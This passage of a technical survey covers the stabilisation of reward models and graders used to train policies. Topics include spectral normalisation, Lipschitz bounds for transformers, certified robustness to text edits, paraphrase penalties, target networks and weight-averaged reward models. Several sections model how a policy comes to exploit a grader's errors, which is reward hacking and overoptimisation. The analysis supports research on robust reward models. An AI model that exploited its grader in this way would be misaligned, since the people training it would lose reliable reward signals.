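*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence that smoothness isn't the main cause. The grader predicts the future score of each possible action in an Atari game, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. Normalizing only the second-to-last layer raised the median score over 54 games from 119% to 178% of human performance for a basic agent, and from 182% to 248% for a stronger one. Normalizing too many layers hurt performance. The correct predictions are not smooth, since a small change in a ghost's position in Ms. Pac-Man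 can decide whether the player survives.

In tests of 2,400 agents on simplified games, normalized graders were not consistently smoother than ordinary ones, and smoothness correlated only weakly with performance. Gogianu and colleagues then recovered the gain from spectral normalization without normalizing the network, by dividing its gradients by the spectral norms that normalization would have used. This worked even with the norms of all hidden layers, although networks failed to train when spectral normalization was applied to all of those layers.

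This is partly because the optimizer, Adam, divides by the recent gradient size plus a small constant ε. If ε were zero, rescaling the gradients would make no difference. Because it isn't, dividing the gradients by ρ has the same effect as multiplying ε by ρ. As the weights grow during training, ρ grows too, which makes the steps smaller. In these agents, spectral normalization acted largely as a schedule for the grader's learning rate.

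Smoothness may matter more when the policy learns from the grader's slope, as a GAN generator does. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, studied simulated robots trained this way. Replacing the small policy and critic networks with deeper ones made the policy's gradients grow and spike. These are average scores over ten runs, with a maximum of 1,000.

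| Task | Small network | Deep network | Deep network, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Stand on one leg | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reach a target | 756 | 77 | 802 |

Bjorck and colleagues normalized every layer in these deep networks except the first and last. Those two layers could be arbitrarily steep, so the critic had no overall Lipschitz bound. As with the convolutional graders, normalization stabilized training but guaranteed nothing about the final grader.

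### The price of a bound in transformers

Reward models for language are usually transformers, and a guaranteed bound is harder to obtain for these, partly because of attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) still describes the task as challenging. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured the drop in performance from enforcing a bound most directly, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained language models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text, and constrained the weight matrices after every step. Besides spectral normalization, they used "caps", which shrink only the singular values above a limit and leave the rest nearly unchanged.

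| Lipschitz bound | Constraint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | spectral normalization | 21.2% |
| 10^105 | hard cap | 34.8% |
| 10^110 | soft cap | 36.5% |
| 10^134 | spectral normalization | 36.2% |
| 10^264 | spectral normalization | 39.5% |
| none | none | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10^264 matched the unconstrained one only after training on four times as much text. Its bound is useless as a guarantee, since it allows the outputs for two inputs a billionth apart to differ by 10^255. The calculation combines the worst case of every component, and the looseness compounds as in the two-layer example. In practice, the model's largest internal value on one large batch was 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model. The constrained models also trained stably without the usual normalization layers, whereas the same architecture diverged when Newhouse and colleagues removed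 the constraints.

A small bound does little harm to performance on easier tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, with a lower loss than a standard baseline, although the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45% but bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. When an attacker altered the images to cause mistakes, the classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy. This is evidence of robustness, but only to small changes in existing images, and a policy can produce entirely new outputs.

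### What a bound certifies

If a grader's Lipschitz constant is at most L, the scores of any two outputs x and y satisfy

|D(x) − D(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖.

With L = 1, this rules out the defect from earlier sections, a bonus of 1,000 for outputs above 50.

The certificate is weaker for images because distances add up over many coordinates. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, moves the image a distance of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, so its score can change by as much as 5.5 even with L = 1. Under the reward-model loss in the first section, a score difference of 5.5 corresponds to 99.6% confidence that one output is better.

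The value of L also means little unless it is compared with the usual gap in score between good and bad outputs. Dividing every score by L turns any grader with a bound of L into one with a bound of 1, without changing how it ranks outputs. The change would not affect a policy trained with GRPO, which rescales the scores anyway.

Even with a tight Lipschitz bound, a grader can be confidently wrong across a whole region of outputs. Suppose its score is 0 for outputs up to 10, rises with slope 1 from 10 to 50, and stays at 40 above 50. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it gives its highest score to every output above 50, all of which are bad. The bound doesn't prevent this error because neighboring outputs get similar scores. A gradual rise may even be easier to exploit than a sudden bonus at 50. A policy at 20 that follows the slope would get no signal from the sudden bonus, but it can follow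 the gradual rise all the way to 50.

The bound forces large errors to spread to nearby outputs. If the grader's score changes by at most L per unit of distance between outputs, and true quality by at most Q, then the grader's error (its score minus the true quality) changes by at most L + Q per unit. With L = Q = 1, an error of 40 at one output takes at least 20 units to fall to zero.

The same inequality means that correcting the grader at one output also limits its error at nearby outputs. If retraining brings the error at one output to 0, the error at any output within 5 units is at most 10. One labeled exploit can therefore improve a bounded grader across a whole neighborhood, but there may be far too many neighborhoods to cover. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, covering a ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^3072 of them, or about 10^925. Co-training supplies corrections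 only in the neighborhoods that the policy visits.

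## What smoothness means when the input is text

A Lipschitz bound depends on a distance between outputs. For images, this distance is easy to calculate by subtracting one grid of numbers from another. Text does not allow this arithmetic, since no word lies halfway between "safe" and "dangerous", and subtracting a six-word answer from a seven-word answer is meaningless. The score therefore has no slope with respect to the text itself. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about computer files, where adding 0.07 to a byte does not produce another byte.

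The inequality from the previous section still works if some distance d(x, y) between texts replaces ‖x − y‖:

|D(x) − D(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

The guarantee a Lipschitz bound provides depends on the choice of d, the distance between texts. If d counts edits, any two different texts are at least 1 apart, so every grader with scores between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even one that gives each text a random score.

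### Edits, embeddings and meaning

Suppose a user asks whether a drug is safe for children, and the drug is safe. A good grader should give a high score to "The drug is safe for children" and a very low one to the same sentence with "not" inserted. It should give a paraphrase of the first sentence about the same score as the original.

| Compared with "The drug is safe for children" | Words edited | Positions that hold a different word | Change in meaning |
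|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is not safe for children" | 1 | 4 | reversed |
| "Children can take this medicine without harm" | 7 | 7 | almost none |

The number of edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It wrongly places the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, so no value of L both allows a large score gap for the negation and keeps the paraphrase's score close to the original's. If the correct answer should score 8 points above its negation, L must be at least 8 per edit, and the paraphrase may then score up to 56 points above or below the original. If L is 1, the correct answer can beat its negation by at most 1 point, which is 73% confidence under the reward-model loss.

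Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token. Comparing two texts position by position overstates the size of an insertion, because adding "not" at the start of a 500-word answer shifts every later word by one place. Averaging each text's vectors avoids this but discards word order, so the distance between "safe but not cheap" and "cheap but not safe" would be zero.

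Distance in meaning would handle both sentences correctly, but nobody can calculate it exactly, so developers estimate it with another model. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on altered texts. For some types of alteration, it keeps only versions whose sentence embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. One of these alterations deletes a random word, which could be "not", and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such changes do not always preserve meaning. If a grader's training relies on a similarity model of this kind, the policy may be able to exploit the similarity model's errors too.

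### Slopes at points that are not text

The grader's score is differentiable with respect to the token embeddings, so developers can apply a gradient penalty there. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost no point in that space corresponds to a token.

A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Put "safe" at s = 0 and "dangerous" at s = 1, and let the score be

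D(s) = 4 − 8(3s² − 2s³).

The score falls from 4 to −4 between the two words, yet its slope, −48s(1 − s), is zero at both. R₁ and R₂, which measure the slope at real and generated outputs, would both be zero. WGAN-GP samples points in between, where the slope gets as steep as 12, but no policy can output those points.

A bound that holds everywhere in the embedding space limits how much the scores of actual texts can differ. With L = 1, the scores of the two words in the example could differ by at most 1 point. However, the grader usually learns its embeddings too. If training doubles every embedding and halves the first weight matrix, the slope halves but every text keeps its score. A grader can therefore satisfy an embedding penalty without becoming less sensitive to words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with certificates, which are proofs that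 a classification will not change within a given distance. Certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover edits of any size.

### Why standard attention has no global bound

Spectral normalization bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the bounds of its layers, so every layer must have a finite bound. Transformers contain self-attention layers, which replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

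Their proof is easiest to follow with one number xᵢ per token. The output for token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢxⱼ),

where a is a learned constant and the weights Pᵢⱼ sum to 1 over j. When xᵢ = 0, all N tokens get equal weight, and the derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ is

a · Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens' numbers. This variance has no upper limit.

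For example, let a = 1 and let the three tokens be 0, m and −m. The derivative for the token at 0 is (2m² + 1)/3, which is 1 for m = 1, 67 for m = 10 and 6,667 for m = 100. At m = 100, moving that token from 0 to 0.1 shifts almost all the weight to the token at 100, and its output jumps from 0 to nearly 100. Kim and colleagues warn that this sensitivity may destabilize training when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

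They also designed a version that does have a bound. It calculates the weights from squared distances between vectors instead of products, and uses the same weight matrix for both vectors in each comparison. The bound grows roughly as √N log N, where N is the number of tokens, so it is about 20 times larger for 10,000 tokens than for 100.

The theorem matters less for real text than it may appear to, because a finite vocabulary gives a finite set of embeddings. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that assuming bounded inputs is therefore not a serious limitation in practice. Standard attention has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with sequence length and input size. A finite bound may still be too large to be useful, like the bound of 10^264 in the previous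 section.

### Certificates that count edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids attention layers by using small convolutional classifiers that read text one character at a time. For each layer, the paper calculates a constant that limits how far the layer can spread two inputs apart. After the first layer, the inputs are sequences of vectors instead of characters, so the paper uses a generalized edit distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. The embedding table's constant is the larger of the length of its longest vector and the largest distance between any two of its vectors, so scaling up the embeddings raises the bound without any benefit.

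G, the product of the layers' constants, is the most that one edit can change the margin between the winning class's score and another's. If the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, no two edits can change the classification. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by its constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

The table gives the share of texts the classifier got right and the share it got right with a guarantee. The middle column comes from testing every possible single-character edit. Each dataset's results are for the setting that certified the most texts at one edit.

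| Dataset | Accuracy | Correct after every possible single edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On the first three datasets, the certificates did not cover many texts that were safe from any single edit. But computing a certificate is much faster than testing every edit. On AG-News, it took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds.

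Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding G to the loss as a penalty instead of fixing it at 1. With no penalty, an SST-2 classifier reached 89.0% accuracy with a G of about 2,850, and none of its classifications could be certified. A weak penalty cut G to 65 and accuracy to 80.8%, but still none could be certified. The strongest penalty certified 55.7% of the texts, but only because the classifier had become nearly constant. Its accuracy was 56.2%, close to the 55.7% it would get by always giving the same answer. The flat grader in the small game is similarly useless despite its perfect bound.

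The method does not yet cover transformers. Besides the problem with attention, most transformers use a tokenizer that groups characters into tokens, and a bound would have to account for how changing one character affects the grouping.

### Certificates from random deletion

RS-Del is a different method that works with any classifier. It deletes each element of a sequence with probability p, classifies the shortened copy, and repeats this thousands of times. It then predicts the class that came up most often.

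To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose the winning class gets a share μ of the votes and an attacker replaces r elements. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the shortened copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. With two classes, the winner still has at least half of them as long as μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, or

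r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p.

Huang and colleagues proved that the same limit covers insertions and deletions. Even with a unanimous vote, the limit is only 6 edits at p = 0.9, and 138 at p = 0.995. They tested the method on malware detection, where the input is a file of bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the median certificate covered 137 edits, and accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without deletion. Large files evidently contain enough redundant evidence that one byte in 200 is usually sufficient.

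*CERT-ED* (2024) applied the method to text and to more than two classes. AdaptDel then varied the deletion rate with the length of the text, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognizable. The table compares a fixed deletion rate of 90% with rates tuned to length, with the language model RoBERTa as the classifier. The radius is the average number of word edits a certificate covers, counting misclassified texts as zero.

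| Task | Accuracy, no deletion | Accuracy and radius, fixed rate | Accuracy and radius, tuned rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam detection | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The method is least effective on Yelp, where telling a three-star review from a four-star one may depend on a few words. That is because, at a deletion rate of 90%, the word "not" is missing from nine copies out of ten, so the vote cannot depend on it. Grading an answer often depends on such words. RS-Del gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate covering one edit would force the classifier to get at least one of those two neighbors wrong. *AdaptDel*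 also describes edit distance as only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning.

Deletion helps against some attacks that go beyond the certified radius. In a test on 200 IMDB reviews, an attack that replaces important words reduced the accuracy of the length-dependent method from 86.5% to 57.5%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on adversarial examples from 94% to 6%. But each certificate in the table took 5,000 runs of the classifier, which would be a lot of compute for a grader that must score every output in a long training run.

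A policy can also write an answer from scratch instead of making small edits to an existing text, and that answer will almost always fall outside every certified neighborhood. For a 10-kilobyte file, a certificate of 128 edits covers more than 10^606 files, but there are more than 10^24,000 files of that size.

### Reward models that ignore wording

Wu and colleagues focused more directly on meaning. They started from RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must prefer the better of two responses, and applied 28 transformations that should not change the preference. These included putting quotation marks around the text, adding typos and paraphrasing. In the original math problems, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, evidently because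 it had learned to reward the box.

They then trained a reward model with an added loss term that grows with the difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. For comparison, they trained another reward model by data augmentation, which adds paraphrases to the training data but does not directly penalize differences in score. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases for the benchmark. The table gives accuracy on the original and the transformed test.

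| Category | Standard training | Data augmentation | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from the original test to the transformed test in every category. In three of them, it also raised accuracy on the transformed test by 3 to 4 points. In the safety category, however, accuracy on the transformed test was 2 points lower than with standard training. The drop was smaller there only because accuracy on the original test fell by nearly 6 points.

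The penalty also affected transformations other than paraphrases. On hard chat, the average drop on those transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop on paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Wu and colleagues interpret this kind of result as generalization. Part of it may also be a general loss of sensitivity, which would explain why accuracy on the original test fell in all four categories.

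Results on transformed benchmarks are weaker evidence than results from optimizing a policy. Wu and colleagues chose their transformations without targeting a particular reward model, and they expect targeted ones to do more damage. Training a policy favors the changes that raise its own grader's score. When Wu and colleagues used their reward models for alignment, outputs produced with the regularized model won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced with the standard one. This suggests that the penalty improves the policy's outputs, but a modest win rate does not show how much further optimization the grader could withstand.

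Other regularizers do not use a distance between texts at all. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) constrains the vectors inside the reward model, with the aim of making its scores generalize better. Another approach pushes scores toward zero. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, tested the loss

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

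averaged over pairs, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The usual loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. The penalty removes that freedom. It does not make the score any smoother, since scores of 50 and −50 have a penalty of zero. Under GRPO, a shift shared by all of a prompt's scores would not affect the policy anyway. BaseReward tried values of λ up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default training.

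### Smaller differences teach more slowly

A grader that gives similar scores to similar texts may also give similar scores to good and bad texts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores have low variance across the initial policy's outputs, both the score and the true quality improve slowly. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a more accurate reward model, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

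A policy with two possible answers shows the effect. Let it give the correct answer with probability p = σ(θ), and let the grader score that answer Δ points higher than the wrong one. The variance of the score is p(1 − p)Δ², and following the gradient of the average score gives

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)Δ.

Starting from p = 1%, the policy takes about 108/Δ units of time to reach 50%. That is 13.5 units with a gap of 8 points and 108 with a gap of 1 point, even though both graders rank the answers perfectly. The starting policy matters just as much, since a policy that starts at 10% takes only 13.3 units with the 1-point gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concludes that different policies need different reward models for the same reason.

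GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking but cannot remove noise. Suppose each score also varies with the wording of the answer, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At p = 1%, the policy then learns at about 85% of its noise-free speed if the gap is 8, but only 20% if the gap is 1. A paraphrase penalty could help by reducing the variation due to wording without changing the gap.

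The same equation describes an exploit if p is the exploit's probability and Δ is how many points the grader overrates it by. Shrinking Δ from 8 to 1 increases the time the exploit takes to reach half of the outputs from 13.5 units to 108. Halving its starting probability to 0.5% as well increases the time to about 210 units. Neither change stops the exploit from eventually taking over.

A KL penalty changes this conclusion. With a coefficient β, training settles where the odds of the exploit equal its starting odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). If β = 1 and the exploit starts at 1% of outputs, it ends at 97% when Δ = 8 but only 2.7% when Δ = 1. A smoother grader could therefore prevent an exploit from taking over. But if it shrinks the gap for correct answers by the same factor, it also prevents the policy from learning them, and making β eight times larger would have the same effect. Smoothing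 does more than raising β only if it shrinks the grader's errors more than the real differences in quality.

### Wording and content in co-training

Wu and colleagues used their regularized reward models as graders for alignment, and the certificate experiments involved no policy. None of this shows what happens when a grader keeps learning from the policy's outputs. The small game gives some idea if each output has two parts, its content x₁ and its wording x₂. Let the good output be (0, 0), the policy's output (θ₁, θ₂) and the score −ψ₁x₁ − ψ₂x₂. A paraphrase changes x₂ but not x₁, so penalizing the squared difference between paraphrases' scores amounts to adding γψ₂²/2 to the grader's loss. The rules become

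dθ₁/dt = −ψ₁, dψ₁/dt = τθ₁,

dθ₂/dt = −ψ₂, dψ₂/dt = τ(θ₂ − γψ₂).

The wording follows the equations of the small game with a gradient penalty, so it settles at the good wording, but the content follows the original, undamped equations and keeps oscillating. An ordinary gradient penalty would make both settle, but the grader's score would then no longer depend on content.

The developers do, on the other hand, want scores that don't depend on wording. Once ψ₂ has reached zero, they can freeze the grader, and a new policy will gain nothing by changing its wording alone. In a real reward model, this protection would hold only as far as the consistency learned from the training paraphrases generalizes, and a policy may find a style unlike any of those paraphrases.

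## Target networks and averaged weights

A target network is a copy that lags behind the original network and supplies training signals while the original keeps learning. It changes the timing of the grader's score, whereas gradient penalties and Lipschitz bounds change the score's shape. The idea comes from deep Q-learning, where the copy solves a problem that may not arise when the policy has a separate grader.

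### A regression that moves its own target

Q-learning trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action, with later rewards discounted. These totals are unknown during training, so the algorithm fits each prediction to a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The same network makes both predictions, so every update also changes the targets. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) studies how predictions can diverge when an algorithm builds targets from its own predictions, shares parameters between states, and learns from data that a different policy collected.

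The deep Q-network, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, computes its targets with a copy w̄ of the weights w. A periodic update sets w̄ equal to w every k steps and keeps it fixed in between. A moving-average update replaces w̄ with m·w̄ + (1 − m)·w after every step, where m is slightly below 1.

A constructed example shows how a copy can help. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the right prediction is always zero. The network has two weights, u and v, which are its predictions for two states. The discounted predictions for the states that follow are 2u − 4v and u − 2v, and the first state appears four times as often in the data. Without a copy, the average updates are

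du/dt = 4[(2u − 4v) − u] = 4u − 16v,

dv/dt = (u − 2v) − v = u − 3v.

The trace is 1 and the determinant is 4, so the predictions spiral outward. A copy of the network can instead supply the targets, with the network fitting them fully before each new copy. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, the weights then become u = 2 and v = 1 after the first fit, and both become 0 after the second.

If each fit is only partial, training converges only when there are enough steps between changes to the copy. With learning rates of 0.04 for u and 0.01 for v, training diverges if the copy changes every 10 steps and converges if it changes every 100. The threshold is about 55 steps.

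Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, found the same pattern on Baird's counterexample, a small artificial problem known to make this kind of learning diverge. With a learning rate of 0.01, training diverged at k = 1, 5 and 10 but converged at k = 500 and above. They also proved that if the learning rate decays to zero while k stays fixed, a target network does not affect whether training eventually converges, because k tiny steps then amount to one small step toward a moving target. With a constant learning rate and a large enough k, the error can shrink geometrically to a level that depends on the noise.

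Some regressions diverge even when a copy of the network supplies the targets. If a network has one weight w and the target is 1.8w̄, where w̄ is the copy's weight, each full fit multiplies the weight by 1.8. A ridge penalty, which pulls the weight toward zero with strength c, reduces this factor to 1.8/(1 + c), so training converges when c exceeds 0.8. The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues relies on such a penalty. It also requires predictions that are linear in the weights, a copy that changes much more slowly than the original, and limits on the size of both sets of weights. With the penalty, training converges to the solution of the penalized problem rather than the original one.

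Fellows and colleagues instead propose a regularizer that vanishes when the copy and the original agree, so it leaves the solution unchanged. They argue that it can always make the sequence of fits converge, but the one-weight example appears to be an exception. Its update is −hw + jw̄, with h = 1 and j = 1.8. The regularizer can change h and j but not the difference j − h = 0.8, so the growth factor j/h stays above 1 for every positive h. If h is negative, gradient steps move away from the fit.

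### Why a separate grader is a different case

A reward model's labels come from outside the model, so for a given batch, its training targets don't depend on its own parameters and don't need a target network to stabilize them. Co-training still creates a feedback loop, because the grader's scores train the policy and the policy's outputs change the grader's data. Training the policy against a lagging copy of the grader only adds a delay to this loop and doesn't break it. Critics in reinforcement learning often have both kinds of feedback, since they learn to predict future reward partly from their own predictions while the policy keeps changing. The success of target networks for critics therefore doesn't show that they would help a reward model.

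A copy might still help by reducing noise. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports noisy rewards and unstable training when a policy's reward comes from a discriminator that is still learning. With a fixed, pretrained discriminator, training converged faster and reached higher accuracy. A moving average can reduce noise while the grader keeps learning. If the grader's weights jitter independently at each step, averaging them with m = 0.99 reduces the standard deviation to about 7% of the original. A periodic copy doesn't reduce this noise, because it keeps whatever errors the weights had when they were copied.

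### A lagging grader in the small game

The small game has no noise, so it isolates the cost of the delay. Let the policy follow a copy ψ̄ while the original grader ψ learns from the policy's current outputs:

dθ/dt = −ψ̄, dψ/dt = τθ, dψ̄/dt = α(ψ − ψ̄).

The copy trails the original by roughly 1/α units of time. At a policy learning rate of 0.1, a moving average with m = 0.99 has α = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

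As before, try solutions proportional to e^(λt). The policy's rule gives ψ̄ = −λθ, and the grader's gives ψ = τθ/λ. Substituting both into the copy's rule and multiplying by λ gives

λ³ + αλ² + ατ = 0.

The left side equals λ²(λ + α) + ατ, which is positive for every real λ ≥ −α, so any real root lies below −α. A cubic has at least one real root, which we can write as −r, with r > α. The three roots sum to −α, so the other two sum to r − α, which is positive. They can't be real, since every real root is negative, so they form a complex pair with real part (r − α)/2. The swings therefore grow for every positive α and τ.

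Without the copy, the continuous game went round in closed loops. The table shows the effect of the lag at τ = 1.

| α | Approximate lag | Time per lap | Swing after one lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.3 | 1.03 times as large |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 1.36 times as large |
| 1 | 1 | 7.9 | 6.3 times as large |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15.7 | 23 times as large |

Short lags do about as much harm as learning rates of the same size did in the original game. With α = 0.1, a policy that starts at θ = 1 with flat graders swings to about −3.9 instead of −1, because the copy keeps pushing it left after the original grader's slope has reversed. The cubic would be the same if the grader learned from a lagging copy of the policy while the policy followed the current grader, so it makes no difference which player has the outdated information.

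A gradient penalty changes the grader's rule to dψ/dt = τ(θ − γψ). The same substitutions now give

λ³ + (α + τγ)λ² + ατγλ + ατ = 0.

A cubic λ³ + aλ² + bλ + c with positive coefficients has all its roots in the stable region exactly when ab > c, a result known as the Routh–Hurwitz criterion. Here that means (α + τγ)ατγ > ατ, or

γ(α + τγ) > 1.

When τ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the penalty shrinks the swing by about 80% per lap if there is no lag. At the same settings with α = 2, the left side is 1.25, so the pair still converges, but the swing shrinks by only 22% per lap. With α = 0.1, the left side is 0.3, and the swing nearly triples each lap. Adding a slow copy to a stable run can therefore undo the damping.

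A stronger penalty can prevent this. If τγ² is at least 1, the condition holds for every positive α, so no lag of this kind can make the pair diverge. At τ = 1, γ must be at least 1, but a smaller γ is enough if the grader is faster.

The lag also delays corrections. If retraining suddenly removes an error from the original grader, a moving average with m = 0.99 still has half the error after 69 steps and 1% of it after about 460. The policy can keep exploiting the error during that time. If training settles, ψ̄ equals ψ, so keeping ψ̄ instead of ψ gives no extra protection against a new attacker. In a noisy run, the average may be better to keep because some of the random errors have canceled.

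*CARE* (2026) adds a lag to the reward for video-language models without copying a grader. Its reward depends on an estimate of the model's competence, a moving average (m = 0.99) of the share of correct answers in each batch. The stated reason for averaging is that batches vary in difficulty, so a reward based on the latest batch alone would oscillate. The average also slows the reward's response to real improvement, and it doesn't correct errors in how answers are judged.

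### Averaging outside the loop

Developers can also average weights without letting the average affect training. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*. They trained the generator and discriminator as usual, kept a running average of the generator's weights, and used the averaged weights to produce images.

They analyzed the method on a game equivalent to the small game at τ = 1. If the policy swings between −1 and 1, a moving average with rate α swings between about −α/√(1 + α²) and α/√(1 + α²), or about ±0.1 when α = 0.1. Averaging with the same α inside the loop made the swing 23 times larger each lap. The moving average of the policy never settles, but a uniform average over the whole run converges to the good output in continuous time.

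Averaging weights outside the training loop can't stabilize the training itself. Yazıcı and colleagues proved that near an equilibrium, the averaged sequence is stable exactly when the original training is. When the policy and grader update simultaneously in the small game, the policy spirals outward and its average eventually does too, at a smaller radius.

The method worked well on real images. These are the FID scores (lower is better) for their standard architecture with a moving average (m = 0.9999).

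| Dataset | No averaging | Moving average | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| STL-10 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet (32 × 32) | 24.6 | 21.8 | 26.8 |

The uniform average did worse, probably because the generator did not keep circling the same point, and weights from distant parts of training may not combine into a good network. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the moving average also brought a generator trained with a zero-centered gradient penalty about a third closer to the data. Yazıcı and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair was still cycling despite the penalty, though noise from small batches could also explain it.

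This averaging applies only to the policy, so it neither slows the grader nor corrects its errors. Averaging the grader in the same way would help little in the small game, because the grader's positive and negative slopes cancel over a full lap, leaving the average nearly flat.

### Averaging separate reward models

Averaging graders cancels errors more usefully when the graders are all competent and make different errors. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same preference data. The runs differed in their learning rates, dropout and order of examples, and some started from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training. *WARM* then averaged the final weights into one reward model and trained a policy against it.

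Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless network. It works here because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models close enough that the weights between them also give accurate reward models. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, whereas averaging the scores of ten models requires running all ten.

On a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A separate preference model, not people, judged them. Ramé and colleagues also tracked a control reward that the policy did not train on, which rose and then fell, as in other cases of overoptimization. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. *WARM* averages out the grader's errors without slowing the grader. All the reward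 models finished training before the policy started, so none lagged behind another and the experiment did not involve co-training.

A simple calculation shows why the collapse still comes. Suppose M graders have errors of equal variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ten graders, the variance of the average score is 37% of s² if ρ = 0.3, but 91% if ρ = 0.9. Adding more graders cannot reduce it below ρs². These figures apply only approximately to averaged weights. Ramé and colleagues report that averaging weights removes the effects of wrong labels better than averaging scores does, because each run memorizes those labels differently. But if labelers consistently preferred long summaries, every run would learn that preference and the average would keep it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise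 concludes that weight-averaged reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs but retain some exploitable blind spots.

Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from one reward-model run, which is close to what a moving average does. This was less accurate than averaging separate runs because early checkpoints were poor and later ones were too similar for their errors to cancel. In co-training, the grader's data keep changing, so its checkpoints may vary more. But some of that variation comes from training that corrected the grader's errors, and including older checkpoints in the average partly reverses those corrections.

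### Moving reference policies

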